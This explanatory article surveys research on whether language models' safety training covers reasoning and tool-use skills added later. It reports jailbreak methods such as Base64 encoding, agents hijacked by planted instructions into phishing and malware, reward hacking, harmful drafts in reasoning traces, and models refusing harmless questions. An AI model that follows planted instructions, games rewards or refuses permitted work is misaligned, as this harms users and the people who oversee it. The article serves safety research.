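# Safety coverage of reasoning and tool-use skills trained after safety tuning

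## What does it mean for safety tuning to cover a skill?

Safety coverage is the extent to which a language model's safety training extends to the things the model can do. It matters because developers train these models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. In post-training, the developer then trains it to follow instructions, to refuse harmful requests and, in many recent systems, to reason at length before answering and to use tools such as web search. Developers often train refusals before these newer skills, so a model that refuses to help with a scam in a chat may or may not refuse once it can also search the web.

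Safety tuning covers a skill when the model refuses to do with that skill what it would refuse to do in chat. Training on examples that match the skill can achieve this. Refusals can also carry over from other settings without such examples, but only testing can show whether they have.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses, without any reward. To train refusals, the developer mixes harmful requests paired with refusals into the rest of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data of the open model Olmo 3, reports 2.1 million SFT examples, including 302,406 from a collection of real chatbot conversations, 149,958 from one set of maths problems, and 10,957 from CoCoNot, a safety set built around requests that a model should not simply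 go along with.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of safety examples by removing them from *Tülu 3*, a fully documented recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its maths scores rose by about a point. Removing the maths data instead left safety at 93.5. In this recipe, at least, the two kinds of data had separate effects, and the maths examples did not improve refusals.

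Preference training usually follows. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those labels and then scores new responses, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly. A KL penalty discourages it from moving far from a reference model's outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. Both methods can easily include harmful requests, with the refusal labelled as the better response.

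Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define a verifiable reward as one that comes from "a simple deterministic function", usually yes-or-no and based on the outcome alone. In Tülu 3 the model writes a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the training objective is

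v(x, y) − β · KL, where v(x, y) = 10 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 competition maths problems and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Now suppose somebody asks the model for a fraudulent letter. The maths reward can't score the response because there is no correct answer to compare it with. If the request says that the letter must contain the word "urgent" three times, the instruction checker gives the full 10 to a letter that does so and nothing to a plain refusal. The KL penalty somewhat restrains the model, but training computes it on responses to the training prompts, so it keeps the model's maths responses close to its earlier ones. Maths training may still make the model more or less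 willing to help with fraud, and nothing in the objective would measure that change.

RLVR soon spread beyond maths. In September 2025 *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) still described it as largely confined to formal settings, but by December *Olmo 3* (2025) had extended it to code and general chat. DeepSeek-R1, the first widely used open reasoning model, made the method popular. Such models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to this training, Verma (2026) summarises the sequence as SFT teaching form, preference tuning teaching taste and RLVR teaching judgement, but RLVR teaches judgement only about what the program checks.

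Agentic reinforcement learning applies much the same idea to a model that acts. A search model issues a query, reads the results, perhaps queries again, and answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reviews 13 training frameworks for tool use, ten of which include search, and compares the rewards in three. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, R1-Searcher adds a bonus for searching at all, and ARPO gives partial credit for individual reasoning and tool-use steps. None of the three includes a score for what the model was looking for or why. Research on agents and research on refusals have also developed rather separately. For example, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) excludes reinforcement learning for refusing harmful queries from its scope.

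None of this is inevitable. A developer can add harmful requests to either kind of reinforcement learning and let a judge score the responses, but the developer has to choose to do so.

### Erosion, coverage gaps and more dangerous help

Suppose a user asks for a text message that poses as a woman's bank and gets her to hand over her password. The instruct model, which has been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, declines. The developer then trains it to reason at length, and after that to search the web. Three different things can then go wrong, and people often treat them as one.

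**Erosion** means that the model stops refusing a request it used to refuse. After the reasoning training, the user sends the same words in the same chat window, and the model writes the message.

The classic demonstration involved no reasoning training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained two safety-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless instruction data. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and measured the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the worst score on a five-point scale. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, reduced safety somewhat less in both models. Fraud and deception was among the categories where safety consistently declined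 most. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test which was responsible.

Those models are long out of date, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models with five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 of the main runs that used it, whereas maths word problems left refusals nearly intact in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The maths training consisted of imitating short solutions, so this result may not hold for long reasoning traces or reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned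 models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so erosion, as the word is used here, need not involve losing that distinction.

Safety also erodes within developers' own training pipelines, sometimes at unexpected stages. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average safety score was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after RLVR, so most of the loss came before the maths rewards. Over the two later stages, the score fell from 98.4 to 94.7 on plain harmful requests, but from 88.3 to 62.0 on requests that used a well-known family of role-play tricks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the non-reasoning branch of Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, 3.0% of answers were unsafe after SFT. Preference training raised that figure, and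 the reinforcement learning that followed brought it part of the way back, to 3.9%.

A **coverage gap** is a refusal that the model never learned for the new skill. The search-trained model still refuses to write the fake bank message, but if asked to find out which bank the woman uses, who manages her branch and whether its app has been down lately, it runs the searches. Its earlier behaviour has not weakened. The safety data contained only refusals to write things, and those refusals did not carry over to searching. Long reasoning can also create a gap. If every safety example was a short refusal with no reasoning trace before it, the model may draft the message in its trace while weighing the request and then decline in its answer.

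The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which gave two explanations for why the chatbots of the day were so easy to trick. One was "mismatched generalization", which means that a model's general training covers far more than its safety training, so the model can handle some inputs competently but without any safety behaviour. The other was that the aims of being helpful and being safe can conflict, and an attacker can force the model to choose between them. The clearest example of mismatched generalization was Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned Base64 from its training text, but its safety training had probably never included a harmful request in that form. When the researchers encoded requests in Base64, GPT-4 produced harmful content, including misinformation and instructions for making controlled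 drugs. Attacks that drew on both explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set taken from the developers' own safety tests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. They doubted that scale would help, since a larger model picks up more skills that safety training can miss. In their case, GPT-4 could read Base64 before its safety training began, so its developers could in principle have included encoded requests in that training. When a model instead learns reasoning or search after safety tuning, examples of refusing while using that skill are much harder to write in advance, because the model does not have the skill yet.

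**More dangerous help** is the case that does not show up in refusal counts. Suppose the model wrote the fake bank message for 5 users in every 100 both before and after the new training. The messages used to be clumsy, but now the model works out which pretext would fool a careful person and, with search, checks the branch manager's name. The five messages do more harm, even though refusals neither eroded nor failed to carry over.

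There is less direct evidence for this case. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades how risky and how usable a response is, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. *SafeRBench* attributes the increase in the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, to an "always-help" tendency that made unsafe responses more actionable. This result fits the pattern but doesn't isolate it, because risk can rise when a model complies more often as well as when its help is better.

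One model can have all three problems at once, but each calls for a different remedy. Refusals that later training erodes need to be protected during that training or repaired afterward. Closing a coverage gap requires safety examples that use the new skill. When the model's help has become more dangerous, restoring the old refusal rate is not enough, because that rate was tolerable only while the help was poor.

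### How researchers score safety

The basic measure is the unsafe rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that give real help. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test uses only direct requests and no attack. Tests run to hundreds or thousands of responses, so another language model or a purpose-built classifier usually judges them.

Judges differ in what they count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that received the worst score on a five-point scale. Cao and colleagues sorted answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text, and counted compliance; their two judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers they compared. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a successful attack without grading its quality, so their measure could not show whether the help became more dangerous. Unsafe rates of 10% in one paper and 20% in another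 may therefore differ only because one judge was stricter. Comparisons are most reliable within one study, with one judge and one set of prompts.

A model that refuses every request has a low unsafe rate, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. XSTest, a common test, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing a computer process. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) treats the two rates as in tension and measures them on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A response counts as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers label it one. A single "safety score" can make the two rates hard to tell apart. The Tülu 3 average, for instance, combines refusals of harmful requests with compliance on harmless ones.

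Reasoning models add a complication because their responses have two parts, a reasoning trace and a final answer. Ri and colleagues label only the final answer. Latif and colleagues define three scores: one for the answer alone, one that counts a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer is unsafe, and one from a judge that reads the whole output in a single pass. If the model drafts the fake bank message in its trace and then declines, the response counts as safe under the answer-only score but unsafe under the trace-or-answer score.

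Counting the reasoning trace as well as the final answer can change the result a lot. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The answer and the trace were both unsafe in 52.1% of responses, only the answer in 1.3%, and only the trace in 25.2%. The unsafe rate is therefore 53.4% if only the answer counts and 78.6% if the trace counts too.

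Whether a model's reasoning trace should count toward its safety score depends on who or what reads it. Companies that serve models over the internet usually hide the trace, but anyone who downloads an open model can see it, and another program may act on it. Scoring the trace and the final response separately also helps to show whether safety training shapes the reasoning itself or mainly filters the final response. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, compares the two for this reason. In one test it reports, the model had to guard a password and sometimes gave a correct final response after writing the password out in its trace.

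Trace scores are also less reliable than answer scores. Yun and colleagues had five people label the traces and answers for 100 prompts, then compared six automated judges with those labels. Every judge did worse on traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The best judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the human labels on 90% of answers and 85% of traces, so the 25.2% above, which relies on GPT-4o's labels, has a fair margin of error.

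Sometimes a model gives no answer to score, for example because its output stops before it finishes reasoning. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues tested, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in the AILuminate benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model refused no additional prompts.

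## What did safety tests of the first open reasoning models find?

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, and outside researchers began testing its safety within days. Cisco reported that it got R1 to comply with every harmful request it tried. By DeepSeek's own figures, some of which date from April 2025, R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o. Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things. Neither shows whether reasoning training makes a safety-tuned model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because R1 had not been safety-tuned before its reasoning training began.

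### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the company's method in detail. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, comes from the same base but went through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. R1 is therefore V3's sibling, not its descendant. The training had five steps:

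1. DeepSeek trained V3-Base by RLVR alone, on maths, code, science and logic questions, with rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The result was R1-Zero, which reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.
2. Human annotators and V3 cleaned up thousands of R1-Zero's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
3. A first full stage of reinforcement learning used the same kind of rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
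4. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 others, partly from V3's SFT data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
5. A second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. Reasoning questions featured throughout, but general questions, including those about harm, came in only for the last 400 steps.

The V3 data used in step 4 may have included some refusals, although the paper's description of it lists writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, but not refusals. The explicit safety training came at the end of step 5. DeepSeek had labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a reward model to tell them apart. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, but this safety model also scored the reasoning trace, so DeepSeek made some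 effort to train the reasoning itself to be safe.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares responses with one another. For each question the model writes 16 responses, which receive rewards r₁ to r₁₆, and the training algorithm computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆), where std is the standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek also applied a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for diverging from a reference model. It replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift over a few hundred steps but did not tie it to any fixed earlier version.

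The second stage used general questions only in its last 400 steps because Guo and colleagues found that longer training on preference-based rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model scores higher without getting better. In their example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming fell. Limiting the steps avoided this, but it also kept the safety training short. The first stage used 32 questions per step. If the second did the same, its last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions of all kinds, including maths. DeepSeek had prepared 12,000 questions on harmlessness alone, so the model probably trained on only a fraction of them.

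R1 is an awkward example of reasoning added after safety tuning, because its explicit safety training was limited and came after most of its reasoning training. If R1 turns out to be unsafe, the limited safety training explains that at least as well as damage to its safety from the reasoning training.

The six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 are closer to the case at issue. DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing open models on the 800,000 examples from step 4 without reinforcement learning. Only the largest started from an instruct model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five started from versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 without instruction or safety tuning. The family therefore has only one true before-and-after pair, and comparing those two models can show only the effect of copying reasoning traces.

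### What outside testers found in R1

Cisco's test got the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that Cisco tried 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, which are tricks to get round a model's refusals, and that R1 failed on every one. According to Cisco, however, its researchers took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. The score is the share of requests for which the program found one. R1's score of 100% therefore means that a persistent attacker could get it to comply with every request tested, not that it complies whenever somebody simply asks.

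According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's o1 scored 26% and the other comparison models scored between 36% and 96%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* identifies the model at 96% as Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model. That is 48 of 50 requests, two fewer than R1. Cisco suggested that reinforcement learning, self-checking in the reasoning trace and distillation may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. The results are weak evidence for this, because o1, a reasoning model, did best and Llama, without reasoning training, did almost as badly as R1.

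*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a much broader set of tests, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The largest was AirBench, with 5,694 requests based on government regulations and company policies. The paper also used 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a model that can run code, and 200 simulated conversations in which the model was told to phish a victim.

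R1 was much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini. Its unsafe rate on AirBench was 48.4%, compared with 29.9% for o3-mini. For cyberattacks, the rates were 92.6% and 19.1%. R1 attempted the phishing in all 200 conversations, and o3-mini did so in 5% of them. o3-mini still fully answered 92.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 96.0% for R1, so its lower unsafe rates did not come from refusing everything.

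That is a large gap, but almost any difference between the two companies' products could explain it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how o3-mini's safety mechanisms worked. V3 is a better comparison because it shares R1's base, and R1's results against it were mixed. R1 was safer than V3 on AirBench and on a set of jailbreaks, slightly worse on cyberattacks, and far worse at refusing to misuse the code interpreter. The widest gap on the code interpreter test was in social engineering (manipulating people), where R1 scored more than 50 points below V3.

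Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found a clearer difference. They gave both models 200 HarmBench requests and used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the requests and V3 to 18.0%, which is 60 responses and 36 when calculated from the percentages reported for each category. Half of the difference comes from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave 13 harmful responses and V3 gave one. R1 gave only three more harmful responses than V3 in cybercrime and three more in misinformation, and the two models gave the same number in harassment.

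The large jump on dangerous chemistry is worrying, but it was measured on only 28 requests. A general loss of caution would also have appeared more evenly across the categories. Marjanović and colleagues call the result unsurprising because R1 had not undergone extensive safety training, but they also think it raises questions about reasoning training.

Tests in Chinese gave mixed results. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, compares R1 and V3 on a benchmark based on a Chinese government standard. R1 did worse than V3 on multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, getting 71.4% right against V3's 84.2%. But it refused more of the risky questions that a model ought to turn down, 67.6% against 59.8%. Almost none of either model's answers to those questions counted as harmful.

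So in Chinese, R1 was worse than V3 at labelling risk but better at refusing. The answer format may partly explain its worse labelling. In one example, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 ignored the two options and wrote a statement of the Chinese government's position. Zhang and colleagues call this a safe response, but it doesn't look like a correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

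### The distilled models

Only the 70-billion-parameter distilled model can be compared with its starting point, a Llama model. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison in English and found that the distilled model was usually less safe. The unsafe rate rose from 47.1% to 54.0% on AirBench, from 72.9% to 77.7% on cyberattacks and from 29.6% to 56.8% on misuse of the code interpreter. Prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in the text a model is working on or add instructions to it, also succeeded more often, rising from 25.1% to 39.0%.

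This looks like erosion, and it fits what Qi and colleagues had found with ordinary fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation made the model less safe in all their tests, but in one of their results, jailbreaks succeeded less often against the distilled model (74.6% of attempts) than against the original Llama model (82.1%). They also saw cases in which a reasoning model identified the danger in its reasoning trace and gave a relatively safe answer, which may partly explain the lower rate.

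Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, also tested the 70-billion-parameter model because the full R1 was too big for their hardware, though the title and most of the text just call it DeepSeek-R1. They generated 1,260 unsafe prompts by combining 14 categories of harm with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, with three prompts for each combination. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers manually checked every response it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from DeepSeek's model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

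The researchers themselves add a caveat to the tenfold gap. OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before o3-mini saw them, and each counted as a safe response. Excluding those prompts would raise o3-mini's unsafe rate only to 2.2%, but the filter presumably caught many of the worst ones, so nobody knows how the model would have done without it. OpenAI's older models offer a fairer comparison, because Arrieta and colleagues had tested them on the same prompts when there was no such filter. Before any checking by hand, GPT-3.5 marked 161 of the distilled model's responses as unsafe, about twice the 79 it marked for GPT-4o.

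In a second paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, China Unicom's team (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each of the six distilled models with an instruct model of the same size and family. Four of the distilled models were worse at identifying risky content, and two were better. The team treats this as a before-and-after comparison and refers to the "adverse effects of distillation", but DeepSeek started from the instruct model in only one of the six pairs. The other five pairs compare two different ways of further training the same or a closely related base model.

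In the one valid pair, the distilled model was less accurate than Llama at identifying risk (82.6% against 87.4%), with the biggest drop on questions about discrimination. But it refused slightly more of the risky questions (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful answers (3.5% against 6.9%), which is nearly the opposite of the English result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller Llama-based model benefited from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data because Llama had seen little Chinese. The same could be true of the larger one. If so, distillation weakened refusals in English, where Llama's safety tuning was strong, but helped in Chinese, where it was weak.

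### Why DeepSeek's own figures look better

In a safety report that Guo and colleagues include as a supplement, DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate and comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This rating is fair for plain requests. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the questions, GPT-4o to 22.0% and V3 to 17.6%. On five of the six public benchmarks in the report, R1 and GPT-4o both average 96.1 out of 100.

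When DeepSeek combined the same questions with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232, R1's unsafe rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o's rose only to 30.4% and V3's to 36.4%. The word "moderate" therefore describes R1's behavior only without jailbreaks, and DeepSeek's own data largely support Cisco's finding that R1 is very easy to jailbreak.

The report gives a second set of figures for R1 with what DeepSeek calls its risk control system. This filter checks each conversation for suspicious keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3, which decides whether to retract the response. With the filter on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks drops from 85.9% to 4.3%. That helps people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. The report's text sometimes fails to distinguish filtered from unfiltered results. It praises R1's handling of illegal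 and criminal requests, which matches the 6.6% unsafe rate with the filter. Without the filter, the rate is 28.9%, the worst of any model compared.

R1 did worst on HarmBench among the public benchmarks, with an unsafe rate of 65.0% without the filter, against 33.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributes this result to copyright. For example, R1 supplies the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. Copyright probably explains part of the result, but it cannot explain all of it, because R1 still did 12 points worse than V3 on the six HarmBench categories that Marjanović and colleagues used, which do not include copyright.

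Counting the reasoning trace is a bigger factor. In DeepSeek's own table, R1's unsafe rate on HarmBench falls from 65.0% to 42.0% when the trace is hidden. Counting the trace therefore accounts for 23 of the 32 points between R1 and V3, which has no trace. Zhou and colleagues also found R1's traces less safe than its final answers on all four test sets where they scored both, though the difference on AirBench was only about three points.

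The table below collects the direct comparisons of R1 and V3, all without DeepSeek's filter.

| Test | Run by | R1 unsafe (%) | V3 unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own questions | Guo and colleagues | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| The same questions with jailbreaks | Guo and colleagues | 85.9 | 36.4 |
| HarmBench, trace hidden | Guo and colleagues | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| HarmBench, trace counted | Guo and colleagues | 65.0 | 33.0 |
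| HarmBench without copyright | Marjanović and colleagues | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| AirBench | Zhou and colleagues | 48.4 | 61.2 |
| Help with cyberattacks | Zhou and colleagues | 92.6 | 85.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | Zhou and colleagues | 50.4 | 17.8 |
| A different set of jailbreaks | Zhou and colleagues | 73.9 | 84.6 |
| Risky questions in Chinese | Zhang and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.4 |

R1 does worse in most rows, but the gap varies widely and reverses in three of them. The two jailbreak tests gave opposite results on which model is safer. The judging standards also differed. Guo and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used GPT-4o as the judge, but gave it different instructions. On AirBench, a response was safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. DeepSeek's judge could call a response safe if it engaged with the question, acknowledged the ethical risks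 and offered suitable cautions. Such choices can change results substantially. The 70-billion-parameter model had an unsafe rate of 12% in Arrieta and colleagues' test and 54% on AirBench.

Even a consistent gap between R1 and V3 would not show that reasoning training was the cause, because the two models also differed in their SFT data, rewards and amount of safety training. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need matched comparisons in which they change one thing at a time.

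### More harmful help from stronger reasoners

Zhou and colleagues also tried to measure how dangerous the unsafe responses were, which refusal counts don't capture. For AirBench, they kept only the questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. They then scored those answers with two reward models, which other researchers had trained to predict how helpful people would find an answer. R1's unsafe responses scored as more helpful than V3's, and the distilled model's scored as more helpful than Llama's.

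Keeping only the shared failures is a good design, because a model can't score higher just by complying more often, as it could in *SafeRBench*. The scoring is the weak point, because nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Reasoning models tend to write longer and better-organised answers, and a reward model may give those higher scores whether or not the content is correct.

The phishing test measures something closer to actual harm. Each model had to manipulate another language model playing the victim, and Llama 3.3 graded the attacker's technique from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. For persuasion alone, they scored 3.78 and 2.58. The distilled model averaged 1.96, slightly above the 1.61 of the Llama model it came from. All four attempted the attack in at least 96% of conversations, so it would have been almost impossible to tell from refusals which was the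 most dangerous.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning brings greater potential harm. Their data support this within each pair, but V3 was better at phishing than the distilled reasoning model, so general ability clearly matters too. The scams were also simulated and graded by a language model, which is weaker evidence of harm than real people losing money. Still, other evidence also links reasoning to more harmful answers. Arrieta and colleagues noticed that many of the distilled model's unsafe answers were excessively detailed, while o3-mini's were often borderline. DeepSeek itself warns that R1's reasoning gives dangerous plans "better operational feasibility and executability".

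On AirBench, R1 gave unsafe responses less often than V3, but its unsafe responses were probably more useful to the person asking. Whether R1 is safer overall depends on how much more harmful those responses are, and the reward scores are not enough to determine that.

### Newer open models

DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. Later that year, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated the model. NIST reports that R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

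CAISI also tested the models as agents, including their use of tools, which the original R1 lacked. It planted malicious instructions to divert the agents from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the US models to follow them. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. An agent that follows planted instructions may still have all the refusals it learned in chat, because resisting instructions from a third party is a separate skill that developers have to train.

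CAISI may have compared bare open models with commercial services that have filters around them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says the evaluators ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' services, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which aren't downloadable. However, the comparison also included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open reasoning model, and the article puts the US models' compliance with jailbroken requests at only 5% to 12%. If that range includes gpt-oss, a model can be open, able to reason and still fairly resistant to well-known jailbreaks.

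NIST's CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another open Chinese reasoning model, and found it highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to R1-0528's, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Political censorship is different from safety tuning, but the result shows how narrowly a trained restriction can apply, since the model can plainly process the same subjects in all four languages.

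DeepSeek's models have become much more capable since R1, but they are still easy to jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area. One public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked without any changes.

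## Is reasoning training itself the cause of the lower safety scores?

Two 2026 studies compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and both found the reasoning models less safe on most tests of harmful requests. Neither shows that reasoning training caused the difference. One compared most of its reasoning models with instruct models they weren't trained from. The other's clearest result is about the effect of reasoning before answering, regardless of how the model was trained.

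### What a fair test needs

A fair test would take a safety-tuned instruct model, give reasoning training to a copy of it, and have the same judge score both models' answers to the same harmful requests. Comparing R1 with V3 isn't a fair test because they differ in more than reasoning training.

Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both found that training on harmless instruction data can weaken a model's refusals. If a reasoning model is less safe than an instruct model with no further training, the cause could therefore be further training of any kind. The better comparison is a copy of the instruct model trained for just as long on the same questions, but with short answers instead of reasoning traces.

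Response length is harder to control for. Reasoning training makes a model write more, which gives it more chances to produce something harmful. A low output limit can also cut a response off before the harmful part, or before any answer. Researchers can give every model the same generous limit and score the final answer separately from the reasoning, but they can't remove the effect of length entirely, because the training itself teaches models to write at length.

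A fair test also has to separate the training from the mode of answering. Let U(I, off) be the unsafe rate of the instruct model, which answers directly. After reasoning training, the new model R can answer with its reasoning on or off. The total change then splits into two parts:

U(R, on) − U(I, off) = [U(R, off) − U(I, off)] + [U(R, on) − U(R, off)]

The first bracket is the change from training when the model answers directly. The second is the effect of writing a reasoning trace first. Comparing an instruct model with a reasoning model gives only the total. To measure each part, researchers can insert an empty reasoning section so that the reasoning model goes straight to its answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) did this with Olmo 3's reasoning checkpoints, though to study output diversity rather than safety.

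### Three routes from instruct model to reasoning model

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ten reasoning models with five instruct models, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped the reasoning models by training route into SFT on reasoning traces (three s1.1 models), reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR and two Qwen3 models) and distillation (four of DeepSeek's distilled models). The SFT and distillation routes are similar, since both train models to imitate traces.

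The tests covered safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy and robustness. Robustness here means handling questions about events after the model's training data ends. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers. The table shows some of their group averages, in percent.

| Measure | Instruct | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
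| Toxicity, told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct ethical judgements (higher is better) | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Refusals on events after training (higher is better) | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
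| Safety score (higher is better) | 80 | not tested | not tested | 20 |

The SFT models did worst on most measures, but this looks more like general damage than a loss of caution. They leaked personal data far more often and also refused most harmless ethics questions. The smallest SFT model refused every short ethics question when the prompt contained no worked examples and none when it contained five, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. It also scored lower than its instruct baseline on all three maths tests, including 42.4% against 49.8% on MATH500, so better reasoning can hardly explain its safety results.

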